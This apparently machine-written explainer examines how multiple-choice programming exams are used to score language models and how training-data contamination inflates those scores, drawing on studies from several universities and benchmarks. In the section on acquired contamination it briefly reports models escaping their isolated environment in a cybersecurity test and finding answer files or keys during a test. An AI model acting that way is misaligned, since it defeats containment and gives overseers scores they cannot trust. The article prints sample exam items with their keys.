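# Multiple-Choice Exam Questions as a Test of Language Models' Programming Ability, and the Problem of Contaminated Training Data

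## What is being measured, and why exposure matters

A multiple-choice question (MCQ) is an exam question with a fixed list of answers, from which the candidate picks one or more. Universities and online courses set MCQs for programming students because they are quick to mark. Since at least early 2023, researchers have also given them to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and treated the share of correct answers as a measure of programming ability. But exam questions circulate on course sites and in study guides, and developers train language models largely on text from the web, so a model may have been trained on a question before being tested on it. Contamination is the presence of test questions, their answers, or close derivatives of either in a model's training data. Inflation is the part of a score that is due to contamination rather than ability.

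### One question and how to mark it

Here is a short question about Python, a common first programming language. It adapts one from Savelka, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models (GPT) Struggle to Answer Multiple-Choice Questions about Code*, with letters in place of numbers:

```
What does this program print?

letters = ["a", "b", "c"]
result = []
for x in letters:
    result.insert(0, x)
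print(result)

A. ['a', 'b', 'c']
B. ['a', 'a', 'a']
C. ['c', 'c', 'c']
D. ['c', 'b', 'a']
```

The program and the line above it form the stem. The correct option, or key, is D because `insert(0, x)` puts each new item at the front of the list, so the last letter ends up first. The other options are distractors, wrong answers that should look plausible. A student who thinks `insert` adds to the end of the list may choose A, and one who has lost track of what `x` holds on each pass may choose B or C. *Experiences and Lessons Learned Creating and Validating Concept Inventories for Cybersecurity* (2020) describes designing questions so that an expert would easily find the best answer and a student with a poor grasp of the subject would find at least one distractor attractive. Where possible, the distractors came from misconceptions that students had revealed in interviews.

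To test a model, a researcher puts the question into a prompt. Savelka and colleagues used a short preamble, the question, the options on separate lines with a capital letter before each, and a closing cue for the correct answer. The model continued the text with its choice, which the researchers compared with the answer key. Even marking only the letter requires a rule for finding it in the reply. The script in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) takes the first character of the reply if it is a valid option letter, and otherwise searches backwards through the lines for a letter standing alone. Taken literally, this rule would record a reply beginning "Answer: D" as choosing A, because the first character of "Answer" is a valid option letter.

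A second method, used in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025), is to prompt the model to reason step by step and then give a letter between fixed tags. For the list question, this lets the model write out the list after each pass of the loop, as a student would on scrap paper.

The third method uses the model's probabilities instead of its written answer. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), so a researcher can compare the probabilities of A, B, C and D and take the highest as the model's answer. Alternatively, the researcher leaves the list of options out of the prompt and measures how probable the model finds the text of each answer, usually with a correction because long answers are less probable than short ones. *OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) reports that, on one set of science questions,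 Llama 3 8B scored 60.2% on a public leaderboard that used the answer texts and 78.6% in the developer's own report, which used the letters. Training data played no part in this 18-point gap, so two scores are comparable only if they were marked the same way. Some models do not return probabilities, and *MORABLES* (2025), a benchmark built on fables, lists Claude 3.5 and Gemini Flash 2.0 among them. If a model reasons before it answers, the probability of its first token is also not the probability of its final answer.

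These scores have to be compared with the chance level, the accuracy expected from random guessing. The chance level is 25% for a question with four options and 50% for a true/false question, so a test with equal numbers of each has a chance level of 37.5%. It is one in six for a question that requires picking the two correct options out of four. Guessing inflates even scores that are well above chance. If a model scores 65% on four-option questions and guesses blindly whenever it does not know the answer, it knows the answer to only about 53% of them.

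### What the score is supposed to show

"Programming ability" could mean knowing the rules of a language, such as that `**` stands for exponentiation in Python, tracing a program line by line to work out what it does, or writing a program that does a given job. Savelka and colleagues, drawing on older research into teaching, treat comprehending and generating programs as distinct mental processes, and in their opening example a model does one without the other. A short program divides the number a user types by the count of characters typed. The early 2023 version of ChatGPT explained the program correctly line by line and also wrote a correct version from a description. But when asked what the program prints if the user types 0, it picked an error message instead of the right answer, 0.0. That version is long out of date, but the example is a reason not to assume that skills that usually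 go together in a student also go together in a model.

Exam questions test these skills unevenly. "What does this print?" tests tracing, and "the `**` operator performs..." tests knowledge of rules. Fill-in-the-blank questions come closest to writing code, but the candidate still only has to recognise the right line among three or four supplied ones. Because no multiple-choice question requires the candidate to write a program, a high score is direct evidence about rules and tracing, but at best indirect evidence about writing code.

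Even that narrower reading assumes that the candidate has not seen the questions before, which human exams usually take for granted. A teacher who sets forty questions wants to know how well the candidate would do on the thousands of others that would have served equally well. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the questions in a test as a random draw from a hypothetical, infinite pool, and the average score on the draw as an estimate of the average over the pool, which is the skill of interest. The estimate works if the candidate does about as well on the drawn questions as on the rest. A candidate who has studied the drawn questions does better on them than on the rest, so the score is no longer informative about the pool. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) begins with two students who both score 92%, one by reasoning and the other by using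 the answer key. A lecturer can guard against the second case by writing a new exam every year and keeping it secret. A researcher who tests somebody else's model with published questions cannot do this, and usually cannot find out what the model was trained on.

### How a question gets into a model

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes in unusual detail how developers build a model. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across up to 5.9 trillion tokens of text, including web pages and academic PDFs. A shorter stage of 100 billion tokens follows, with material chosen to strengthen code, mathematics and question answering. The developers then tune the model, first on example answers, next on pairs of better and worse answers, and finally with reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers, such as those a program can verify.

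A quiz can enter the training data at any of these stages, and it would be very hard to notice. At about 100 tokens each, 530 questions come to 53,000 tokens, roughly one part in a hundred million of the pretraining text.

Developers usually announce a training cutoff, the date after which they say no text entered the training data, so a question first written after that date should not be in that data. Angulo and colleagues caution that outsiders cannot verify these dates and that later rounds of training make them less clear.

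The Olmo team published the data for every stage, which few others do. Many developers release a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, but not the training text. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) gave 13 companies transparency scores out of 100. The average was 40, down from 58 a year earlier. Training data was among the topics companies were least open about, and none adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it reported results on.

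Companies keep their training data private for commercial and legal reasons. When the developer xAI sued California over a disclosure law, it argued that training datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). Orr (2026) points out in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* that copyright lawsuits give companies another reason not to disclose their data. The California law still took effect in January 2026, and the European Union has a similar one, but both require only a summary of the training data. OpenAI's summary lists broad categories, such as publicly available internet sources and licensed datasets, so readers cannot tell from it whether a particular Python quiz was in the data.

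### Forms of contamination

A model can meet a question in several forms, some of them a long way from the exam paper. Angulo and colleagues sort contamination into five types according to which precaution each one gets past. Three of the types cover the forms most likely to affect an exam question:

| What the training data contains | Example for the list question | Type in Angulo and colleagues |
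|---|---|---|
| The question with its key | A web page with the program, the options and "D" | Direct |
| The question without its key | The same page with the answers removed | Direct |
| A paraphrase or translation | The original version with numbers, or one in Spanish | Direct |
| The source material | The lesson whose worked example became the question | Derivative |
| A familiar template | Hundreds of other exercises that reverse a list this way | Distributional |

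Exposure to a question counts as direct contamination if keeping the question private would have prevented it. This includes paraphrases as well as exact copies. It also includes questions that appear without their answer key, though these help the model less because it can recognise the wording but has no answer to recall.

Keeping questions private does not prevent derivative contamination, because the lesson was public before anyone wrote the question. This type is awkward for programming because examiners expect students to have read the lesson. Angulo and colleagues answer that prior access is a problem only when it lets a system reach the score without using the ability claimed. By that standard, a model may learn what `**` does from the Python documentation, but recalling the printed output of a lesson's worked example is a problem because the model skips the tracing that the question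 was meant to test.

Distributional contamination is even subtler, because the question can be new. After training on enough list-reversing exercises, a model could answer "reversed" without working through the code. It would then get the question wrong if `insert(0, x)` were changed to `insert(1, x)`, which makes the program print a, c, b.

The fourth type, temporal contamination, concerns questions whose answers depend on an event that happened after the question was written but before the model's cutoff, as in a forecasting test. It hardly affects exam questions about code, because the output of a five-line program does not depend on later events.

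In the fifth type, acquired contamination, the model gets the answer during the test. It may find the quiz and its key on the web, or an answer file left on the test machine. It may even break out of its isolated environment, as models did in a cybersecurity test in July 2026. A private question set or a late publication date doesn't rule this out, because it depends on the particular run, but giving the model a plain prompt and no tools does. A Python interpreter is harder to judge, because the model can use it to run the program and read the answer from the output. Programmers do this routinely, so it is acceptable if the claim is about getting programming work done, but it invalidates the test if the claim is about tracing.

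Few people who publish scores address any of this. Two outside coders reviewed 38 system cards, benchmark papers and evaluation reports for Angulo and colleagues. Only 5% of the documents fully reported their controls against direct contamination, and none covered all five types of contamination. The coders often disagreed, so the percentages are rough, but such reporting is clearly rare.

### How much exposure adds to a score

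Let c be the share of test questions that the model saw in training. Then

score = (1 − c) × accuracy on unseen questions + c × accuracy on seen questions.

Suppose a model takes a test of 530 questions, the size of the set that Savelka and colleagues collected, and saw a fifth of them in training. It gets 65% of the unseen questions right and 95% of the seen ones, so its score is 0.8 × 65 + 0.2 × 95 = 71%. If it would also have gotten 65% of the seen questions right without having seen them, exposure inflated the score by 6 points, or about 32 extra correct answers. But questions that spread across the web may be easier than average, in which case part of the 30-point difference between seen and unseen questions is not due to exposure.

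The formula has three unknowns, but the researcher observes only the score. A score of 71% also fits a model that saw none of the test and has a true accuracy of 71%, or one that saw half the test and gets only 47% of unseen questions right. High accuracy also limits how much exposure can raise the score. A model that answers 90% of unseen questions correctly can gain at most 2 percentage points from having seen a fifth of the test.

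Scores also depend on luck in the choice of questions. Miller gives the standard error, the typical size of this effect, as √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the score as a fraction and n is the number of questions. For scores around 65% or 71%, it is about 2 points with 530 questions and about 5 points with 100. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, so the interval around the inflated 71% is roughly 67% to 75% on the long test and 62% to 80% on the short one. The true score of 65% is outside the first interval but inside the second. Related questions, such as several about the same program, can widen the intervals further. In Miller's examples, they made the standard error up to three times as large.

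To detect the 6-point inflation, a researcher needs something to compare the score with, for instance a second test of equal difficulty that the model cannot have seen. Adding questions to the original test only narrows the interval around the inflated score. With 530 questions in each test, the standard error of the difference is about 2.9 points, so a 6-point gap is just large enough to be statistically significant by the usual threshold. With 100 questions in each, the standard error is about 6.6 points, which is larger than the gap.

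A list of which questions the model had seen would make the comparison far easier. On the long test, the 30-point gap between the 106 seen and the 424 unseen questions would have a standard error of about 3 points. Even on the short test, with 20 seen and 80 unseen questions, the standard error would be about 7 points, and the gap would still be easy to detect. Nobody outside the developer has that list when the training data is undisclosed.

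## Models sitting real programming courses

In 2023, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University gave several OpenAI models the same 530 multiple-choice questions from three Python courses. A model from before ChatGPT got 37.5% of them right, and GPT-4 got 84.1%, as Savelka, Agarwal and colleagues reported in *Thrilled by Your Progress!* (2023). OpenAI has since replaced these models, but the papers give enough detail to see which questions the models could answer and to test some explanations for the improvement.

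### The Carnegie Mellon questions

Two of the courses, Python Essentials 1 and 2, are open online courses from the training provider OpenEDG and supply 297 of the questions. The other 233 come from Practical Programming with Python, a project-based course on the Sail() learning platform.

Savelka and colleagues sorted the questions into six types. There are 48 true/false questions, each about a single statement, and 70 that ask the student to pick out the true or false statement from several. Another 83 ask the student to finish a sentence, such as "The `**` operator...". The 110 output questions ask what a program prints, and the 13 fill-in questions ask for the missing piece of a program. The remaining 206 fit none of these types, though some are similar. For example, one asks how many times a nested loop prints "X", which requires tracing the code just as an output question does.

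A question counts as having code if it contains at least one full line of code or if its options are code. By this rule, 358 questions have code and 172 do not. An early table in the series gives 323 and 207, but the results by question type use 358 and 172, which a recount in Savelka's *From GPT-3 to GPT-4* (2023) confirms.

The prompt for the older models began by describing the model as a highly intelligent bot that is good at introductory Python questions. GPT-4 is a chat model, so it got a different prompt, with a sample question and answer and an instruction not to explain. The researchers set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses each token, to 0. At that setting a model always picks the most probable token, so repeated runs should give much the same answers. If a question had two correct options, a model got no credit for finding only one.

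For comparison, Savelka and colleagues also tried a method that requires no understanding. It picks the option with the highest Jaccard similarity to the question, meaning the number of words the two texts share divided by the number of distinct words across the two. This got 124 questions right, or 23.4%. Blind guessing would get about 27% if every question other than the true/false ones had four options, so word overlap is no better than guessing at finding the answer.

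Here are the percentages of correct answers by type. "GPT-3" is the model text-davinci-001 and "GPT-3.5" is text-davinci-003.

| Question type | Questions | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Without code** | 172 | 53.5 | 77.9 | 91.3 |
| True/false | 25 | 52.0 | 80.0 | 92.0 |
| Identify the true or false statement | 44 | 27.3 | 61.4 | 79.5 |
| Finish the statement | 56 | 75.0 | 89.3 | 100.0 |
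| Other | 47 | 53.2 | 78.7 | 91.5 |
| **With code** | 358 | 29.9 | 59.5 | 81.3 |
| True/false | 23 | 52.2 | 43.5 | 56.5 |
| Identify the true or false statement | 26 | 38.5 | 42.3 | 61.5 |
| Finish the statement | 27 | 37.0 | 81.5 | 92.6 |
| Fill in the blank | 13 | 38.5 | 84.6 | 92.3 |
| Output | 110 | 25.5 | 48.2 | 78.2 |
| Other | 159 | 26.4 | 66.7 | 87.4 |

The papers' totals for correct answers differ slightly. GPT-3 has 199 throughout, but GPT-3.5 has 341 in the results by course and 347 in the results by question type, and GPT-4 has either 446 or 448. With the total of 446, GPT-4 scores 81.0% on questions with code and 90.7% on those without.

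There is a bigger discrepancy in the scores for text-davinci-002, the model just before GPT-3.5 in the series. *Can Generative Pre-trained Transformers (GPT) Pass Assessments in Higher Education Programming Courses?* (Savelka, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) reports 301 correct answers, while the paper on code questions reports 342. Both papers describe the same prompt and a temperature of 0, so it is unclear why the scores differ by almost 8 percentage points. A difference of that size could easily be mistaken for the effect of exposure to the questions in training.

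All three models did worse on questions with code, although the gap roughly halved between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Savelka and colleagues caution that these questions may simply be harder. Student scores on the same questions would help settle this, but the papers do not report any. GPT-4 did worst on true/false questions about code, where it got 13 out of 23, compared with the 11 or 12 expected from random guessing.

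The models did best on questions that asked them to finish a statement or fill in a blank. GPT-3.5 got 87.1% of these right, but only 60.1% of the rest. Savelka and colleagues expected this, because training teaches a model to continue text. Exposure to course material would produce the same pattern. Python tutorials often explain that `**` performs exponentiation, but the researchers suspect that training data contains little code paired with its output.

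### Passing the courses

To pass Python Essentials 1 or 2, a student needs at least 70% on each of five tests. GPT-3 failed all ten tests, GPT-3.5 passed four, and GPT-4 passed all ten.

The course Practical Programming with Python relies mostly on automatically graded projects, so it allows a rare comparison between choosing answers and writing programs. On the course's graded multiple-choice tests, GPT-3.5 scored 65.4% and GPT-4 79.0%. On their first attempts at the projects, they scored 53.6% and 71.7%. After several rounds of feedback from the grader, their project scores rose to 66.4% and 83.4%. The test and project percentages are not quite comparable, since a lucky guess can earn a mark on a multiple-choice test but hardly ever on a project.

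Both kinds of score improved from one model to the next, but they could differ widely within a unit. GPT-4 got all ten questions right on the multiple-choice test for the software development unit. On the matching project, which covers debugging, refactoring, testing and packaging, it earned 14 of 95 points at first and 42 after feedback. Part of the shortfall was due to the set-up. The researchers skipped two tasks because they required moving files or using the command line, and GPT-4 could not run the testing and style-checking tools that students had.

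### Explaining a program and misreading it

Here, with different names and messages, is the program that ChatGPT could explain and write, but not answer a question about:

```
try:
    entry = input("Type a number: ")
    print(int(entry) / len(entry))
except ZeroDivisionError:
    print("Cannot divide by zero")
```

The question is what the program prints if the user enters 0. The `input` function returns text, so `entry` is the one-character text "0". Then `int(entry)` is 0 and `len(entry)` is 1, and 0 divided by 1 gives 0.0. ChatGPT chose the error message, which this program can never print. The program would divide by zero only if the input were empty, but then `int(entry)` would fail first with a different error, which the program does not catch.

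Savelka later gave three models the same program and asked each to explain it line by line, write it from a description, and answer the question. GPT-3 failed at all three tasks, GPT-3.5 failed only at the question, and GPT-4 succeeded at all three. Savelka acknowledges that this is an anecdote about one program, but it illustrates a hypothesis from the earlier paper. Code shows human readers what a programmer intended, and it also controls what a computer does. Models learn about code largely from text in which people discuss its purpose, so Savelka and colleagues suggest that models may understand the programmer's intention better than what the computer will do. For example, a program that mentions division by zero looks as if its author meant it to catch a user who types 0.

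GPT-4 still made mistakes of this kind. Savelka and colleagues reviewed the 67 code questions it had answered wrongly, sometimes changing the prompt and asking again. In 13 cases, it seemed to answer according to what the code was meant to do. For example, one program calculated a result, but the last line, which would have printed it, was commented out. GPT-4 answered as if that line would run.

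The largest group, with 19 questions, required several steps of reasoning. One question defined a function called `mystery` and asked which of four calls to it was listed with the right result. GPT-4 could explain the function and find the correct result when asked about it alone, but it accepted all four options when given them together. In another 14 cases, GPT-4 contradicted itself or gave different answers when the researchers repeated the question at a higher temperature. It got 8 more right at a higher temperature, so its most probable answer to those happened to be wrong.

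The last 13 mistakes were partly due to the questions themselves. One asked which option would load a file into a table indexed by month. The option marked correct loaded the table and stored it in a variable, while GPT-4 chose one that only loaded it. The researchers thought the marked answer was better, but they might have given a student the point for a similar explanation. If all 13 answers count as correct, GPT-4's score on questions with code rises from 81.3% to 84.9%.

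A model that had memorised the answer key from contaminated training data would pick the keyed option even when a question's wording was ambiguous. GPT-4's 13 misses are therefore weak evidence that it had not memorised those questions, but they are not evidence about the ones it got right.

The sorting is tentative because it relies partly on GPT-4's explanations of its answers, which may not describe how it reached them. GPT-4 also made some mistakes because it was told not to explain its answers. When the researchers instead asked for an answer followed by reasoning, it corrected some of its multi-step errors.

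### Interpreting the rise

Luck in the choice of questions cannot explain a rise from 37.5% to 84.1%, because every model answered the same questions and the standard error of each score is about 2 points. The new prompt for GPT-4 may have contributed, since it included a worked example that the older models' prompts lacked. The main remaining explanations are greater ability and exposure to the questions in training data.

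As with the 71% in the earlier example, the score alone cannot separate them. If a model gets 95% of the questions right that it saw in training, each of the following combinations produces GPT-4's score of 84.1%:

| Assumption about GPT-4 | Accuracy on unseen questions | Share of questions seen |
|---|---|---|
| It saw none of the questions | 84.1% | 0% |
| It saw a fifth of them | 81.4% | 20% |
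| It was no better than GPT-3.5 on unseen questions | 64.3% | 64% |
| It was no better than GPT-3 on unseen questions | 37.5% | 81% |

The last two rows are hard to believe because GPT-4 was better than its predecessors at so many other things, but that evidence comes from outside the test. The score alone does not favour one row over another, and testing more models on the same questions would only add scores with the same ambiguity. Later models also had later training data, so both ability and the opportunity for exposure to the questions grew over time.

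Results on individual questions give a little evidence about whether newer models had only memorised more answers. According to Savelka, GPT-4 corrected 125 of GPT-3.5's 183 mistakes but got 26 questions wrong that GPT-3.5 had answered correctly. Similarly, GPT-3.5 corrected 192 of GPT-3's mistakes and made 44 new ones. If memorising more answers were the only change, the newer models should not have made so many new mistakes, so something else must have changed too.

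Savelka also looked for common themes among the corrected questions. Many of those that GPT-3.5 corrected required careful tracing, such as this one, in slightly different form:

```
def g(n):
    if n == 0:
        return 0
    return n + g(n - 1)

print(g(3))
```

The function adds 3, 2, 1 and 0, so the program prints 6. A model would now get this right if it had become better at tracing code, but also if it had memorized the answer or seen many other exercises in which a function calls itself to add up the numbers from 1 to n. The themes describe the skills a student needs to answer the questions, and a model may have answered them in another way.

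Comparing the courses gives a rough test of contamination. If models learned the answers from the web, scores should have risen most from GPT-3 to GPT-4 on the two open online courses. The published counts seem at first to fit this. GPT-3 scored about the same on the open courses (38.0%) as on Practical Programming with Python (36.9%), while GPT-4 scored 88.9% on the open courses and 79.0% on Practical Programming with Python.

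However, the last three units of Practical Programming with Python cover data manipulation, web scraping and data analysis, which the open courses do not teach in the same way. Without those units, GPT-4's score is 83.9%. The remaining 5-point gap has a standard error of more than 3, so it could be due to chance. The comparison gives no clear sign of exposure but is too weak to rule exposure out, especially as the papers do not establish who could read the questions on Sail().

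Savelka and colleagues knew of the problem but were "reasonably sure" that the models had not seen the questions in training, because the questions were not in any public data set. They did not test this, and neither did Savelka in the later paper. A developer's web crawler can find an open course even if it is not in a data set. The papers have also worsened the problem for anyone who wants to reuse the questions, because they print about a dozen of them with their options, and *From GPT-3 to GPT-4* marks the correct answers.

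### A new exam in Tübingen

One way to avoid this problem is to give a model an exam on the day the students take it. Bordt and von Luxburg (2023) did this in *ChatGPT Participates in a Computer Science Exam*. On 16 February 2023, the day of a second-year exam on algorithms and data structures at the University of Tübingen, they gave ChatGPT all the questions in 19 conversations. They had the exam as a LaTeX file, which represents even the diagrams as text, so they did not have to leave anything out.

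They then copied ChatGPT's answers by hand onto an exam paper and added it to those of about 200 students. Ten teaching assistants marked one exercise each without knowing about the experiment. Keeping the markers unaware mattered because most of the exam was not multiple-choice, and a marker who knows that an odd proof or drawing came from a chatbot may mark it more or less generously than one who thinks a student wrote it.

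ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, got 20.5 out of 40 points, with a pass mark of 20. The students averaged about 24. One assistant missed part of a mistake when marking ChatGPT's answers, but deducting points for it would still have left ChatGPT with exactly 20, enough to pass. GPT-4 later got 24 points, although this time the marking was not blind.

One exercise consisted of eight multiple-choice questions, five with two options and three with four. GPT-3.5 got six right and GPT-4 got all eight, while blind guessing would get 3.25 right on average. Eight questions are too few to draw much of a conclusion about either model. Bordt and von Luxburg found that, after correcting for guessing, GPT-3.5 did about as well on all the multiple-choice questions combined as on the exam overall.

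GPT-3.5 did well whenever the answer was pseudo-code, an informal description of a program. It got full marks for finding the path with the smallest sum through a grid of numbers, an exercise that many students struggled with. But it did badly when it had to carry out a standard algorithm on a particular graph, which the students found easy. In one exercise, ChatGPT drew a graph with many loops, although the correct answer was a type of graph that by definition has none.

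One would expect this from a model that had read many solutions to similar exercises. Textbooks and websites often explain the grid problem, and the solution hardly changes between them, whereas the order in which an algorithm visits the nodes of a newly drawn graph has to be worked out afresh. Other explanations are possible, such as a general weakness at reading and drawing diagrams in text form.

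The timing makes it very unlikely that GPT-3.5 had seen this exam paper, although Bordt and von Luxburg do not say whether any of the questions had appeared in earlier exams. The model could still have seen questions that follow the same templates. Bordt and von Luxburg point out that solved homework and exams on the same topics are easy to find online, and they conclude that passing the exam does not show that ChatGPT understands computer science.

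A fresh exam also works only once. Bordt and von Luxburg published the whole exam in the appendix of their paper, together with ChatGPT's marked answers, and put the transcripts on the web. If a newer model took the same exam today, nobody could be confident that it had never seen the questions.

### Fifty courses at EPFL

A single exam is a small sample. Borges, Foroutan and colleagues (2024), in *Could ChatGPT get an Engineering Degree?*, compiled 5,579 questions, 3,460 of them multiple-choice, from 50 courses at EPFL, a technical university in Switzerland. The courses ranged from computer science to chemistry, and the questions were in English or French. The researchers excluded questions that depended on diagrams or other images, and the final set left out about 57% of the material they first collected.

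GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 answered each question eight times, with a different prompt each time. GPT-4 scored 55.9% when simply asked for the answer and 65.1% when told to reason first. The prompt alone accounted for this gain of about 9 points. Taking the most common of the eight answers gave 65.8% for GPT-4 and 52.2% for GPT-3.5.

The paper also reports that GPT-4 answered 85.1% of the questions correctly in at least one of the eight attempts. Borges and colleagues use this figure to represent a student who can recognise a correct answer but not produce one. Eight independent blind guesses at a multiple-choice question with four options would include the right answer 90% of the time. GPT-4's attempts were not independent, and many of the questions were open-ended, but a model can still score higher on this measure by giving different answers across attempts.

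The researchers had questions from 12 courses in the bachelor's programme in computer science. GPT-4 got at least half of the questions right in 11 of those courses and at least 70% in six. It tended to do well on questions that involved writing code or text and worse on mathematical derivations, so its average across all subjects probably understates how well it did on programming.

Researchers like multiple-choice questions because marking them requires no judgement beyond finding the chosen letter in the reply. Open-ended answers are harder to mark consistently. GPT-4 marked the open-ended answers, including its own, and teaching staff marked a sample of them. The average grades were close, but GPT-4 and the staff gave the same grade to fewer than half of the individual answers on average. In the software engineering course, GPT-4 gave one set of its own answers an average of 85.9%, while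 the staff gave the same set 62.2%.

The people who taught the courses volunteered questions from previous years' exams, assignments and exercises, so the researchers did not collect them from the web. But earlier students had worked through the material and could have shared it. Almost a third of the questions came from online programmes, which may have reached a wider audience. Borges and colleagues do not list contamination among the limitations, and they describe no check for it in their account of the methods.

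They found that GPT-4 performed worse on harder questions. On bachelor's questions that instructors had rated, its accuracy was 38 points lower for "very hard" ones than for "very easy" ones. It also tended to succeed where students succeeded. Exposure to similar questions in training could produce a similar drop in accuracy, because easy questions are likely to resemble the exercises that fill textbooks and websites. The results therefore don't establish that GPT-4 was solving the problems much as a student would.

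### Old exams from Tel Aviv

*Evaluating Large Language Models on Computer Science University Exams in Data Structures* (Gabay, Maoz and colleagues, 2025) is the most recent of these studies and used the oldest questions. The researchers started with 883 questions, 552 of them with available solutions, from 57 exams that Tel Aviv University set between 2001 and 2018. They drew a random sample of 200 questions, most of them multiple-choice, and put each to the models ten times, five with a plain prompt and five with an instruction to solve it step by step.

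On the multiple-choice questions, OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 56.7% and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 61.5%. Both models date from 2024 and are now well out of date. Two much smaller models, Llama 3 8B (31.0%) and Mathstral 7B (21.9%), did about as well as random guessing, which would score 28% on average. If the two larger models guessed at random whenever they didn't know the answer, GPT-4o knew only about 40% of the answers and Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 47%.

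The choice of exam questions can affect a score more than the choice of model. GPT-4o scored 27 points lower on the Tel Aviv exams than the older GPT-4 did in the Carnegie Mellon study, where it got 84.1%. The Tel Aviv exams cover the theory of data structures, such as how the running time of an operation grows with the amount of data, while the Carnegie Mellon courses teach Python to beginners.

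Telling the models to work step by step made little difference. Gabay and colleagues suspect that the developers had already built such prompting into their models. A simpler explanation is that the models could write out their reasoning in both conditions, so the experiment did not really compare answers with and without reasoning. Even the plain prompt told the model to solve the question, and only a second prompt asked for the final answer as a number.

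Old exams are risky test material because they have had many years to spread. The researchers did not report who had access to these exams, and they did not check for contamination. They translated the questions from Hebrew into English with GPT-4 and briefly checked the translations by hand. Translation makes the exact wording less likely to be in a model's training data, but a model trained on the Hebrew original and its solution could still benefit. Translation can also introduce mistakes that make a question harder or change its answer.

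The models did best on basic topics such as arrays, linked lists and hash tables, and poorly on amortised analysis, which averages the time an operation takes over a long sequence of operations. The researchers suggest that the basic topics may be more common in the training data. If so, the models would have benefited from exposure to the subject rather than to the exams, which is not necessarily a fault in the test.

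The low scores at least limit how many of the exam questions the models could have memorised. Suppose GPT-4o guessed blindly on every question it had not seen and got 95% of the others right. To score 56.7%, it would need to have seen about 43% of the questions. It could surely solve some of the unseen ones, so the true share must be smaller.

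## Benchmarks assembled from exam questions, and what choosing an answer measures

Most of the studies above tested a few models once, on questions from one institution. A benchmark, by contrast, is a set of questions that researchers publish so that others can test new models on it and compare scores. Several benchmarks consist largely of exam and quiz questions, including some about programming. Because benchmarks are reused, their questions and answers stay online while developers gather training data for one model after another.

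### Where the questions came from

Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) introduced the best known of these benchmarks, MMLU, in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*. Students collected its 15,908 questions by hand from free online sources, such as practice questions for the US medical licensing exam and questions written for undergraduate courses. Each question has four options. The questions cover 57 subjects, four of them about computing: high school computer science, college computer science, computer security and machine learning. Each subject has at least 100 test questions.

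Hendrycks and colleagues graded GPT-3 by the probabilities it gave to the four answer letters. The largest version scored 43.9% across all subjects, while the smaller versions did no better than guessing. Crowd workers without special training scored 34.5%. The researchers estimated expert performance at about 89.8%, using the scores of top exam candidates where they had them and educated guesses where they did not.

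C-Eval, from 2023, is a similar benchmark in Chinese, with college programming among its subjects. Song, Diao and colleagues (2024) say computer science makes up less than 5% of broad benchmarks like these, and they built *CS-Bench* to cover it properly. Its 4,838 questions are about data structures and algorithms, computer organisation, networks and operating systems. Some came from public exams and practice tests. The rest, over 70%, came from teaching materials and exam papers at the researchers' own institutions, or from blog articles that the team turned into questions. Song and colleagues say this larger part is not directly exposed on the internet. That may be true of the questions, but a model could still have been trained on the blog articles, which would be derivative contamination.

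CS-Bench mixes multiple-choice and true/false questions with fill-in and open-ended ones, whose answers GPT-4 marks against a reference. The team wrote the Chinese version first, translated it with GPT-4 and checked the English by hand. On the English version, scores ranged from 39.9% for Gemma 2B, a very small model, to 72.3% for GPT-4o. Random answers would score 26.2%.

CSEPrompts is much smaller and more similar to the Carnegie Mellon questions. Raihan, Goswami and colleagues describe its second version in *On the Performance of Large Language Models on Introductory Programming Assignments*. It has 100 multiple-choice questions and 219 exercises that require writing a program. They took 72 of the multiple-choice questions from Georgia Tech's online Python courses and 28 from a Python course by Meta, along with the answer keys on those platforms. GPT-4o got 76% of the multiple-choice questions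 right, GPT-3.5 got 54%, and StarCoder, a model specialised in code, got 6%.

*CodeMMLU* (Manh, Chau and colleagues, 2024) is the largest of these sets, with 19,912 questions in two parts. The knowledge part has more than 11,000 quiz questions from the tutorial sites W3Schools and GeeksforGeeks and from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that developers often use to train models. About 61% of the questions in this part came from Common Crawl, so they were in a likely source of training data before they were in the benchmark. The researchers had three language models rate each question for completeness, clarity and relevance to coding, and dropped about a quarter of the raw material. They also removed near-duplicates and checked a sample by hand.

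For the skills part, Manh and colleagues turned existing programming problems into multiple-choice questions. The largest group, 6,006 questions, asks what happens when a program runs. Others ask for a missing piece of code, a bug fix or a complete solution. Language models wrote most of the wrong answers about code, and the researchers ran these answers to confirm each failed at least half of the relevant tests.

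The last set comes from a Romanian computing contest for final-year school students, which also serves as an entrance exam for the University of Bucharest. *MateInfoUB* (Dumitran, Moroianu and Bucă, 2025) uses 100 multiple-choice questions obtained from the organisers. The researchers described the images in words, translated the text into English with a Google model and checked the translation by hand. Contestants may use a programming environment, and the models could likewise answer with a Python script, which the researchers ran.

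The best model, an experimental version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, was right in Romanian on 96.7% of the easy questions, 85.6% of the medium ones and 76.7% of the hard ones. In each of the four years with student results, all the students who had qualified for the final did better than Llama 3.3 70B, but fewer than 2% did better than Gemini.

| Benchmark | Questions | An early score | A later or higher score |
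|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, all subjects | 15,908 | 43.9% (GPT-3, 2020) | 88.7% (GPT-4o, 2024) |
| CS-Bench, English | 4,838 | 55.9% (GPT-3.5) | 72.3% (GPT-4o, 2024) |
| CSEPrompts, multiple-choice | 100 | 54% (GPT-3.5) | 76% (GPT-4o, 2024) |
| CodeMMLU | 19,912 | 51.7% (GPT-3.5) | 62.4% (o3-mini, 2025) |
| Romanian contest, weighted by difficulty | 100 | 55% (Gemini 2.0 Flash) | 86% (Gemini 2.5 Pro, 2025) |

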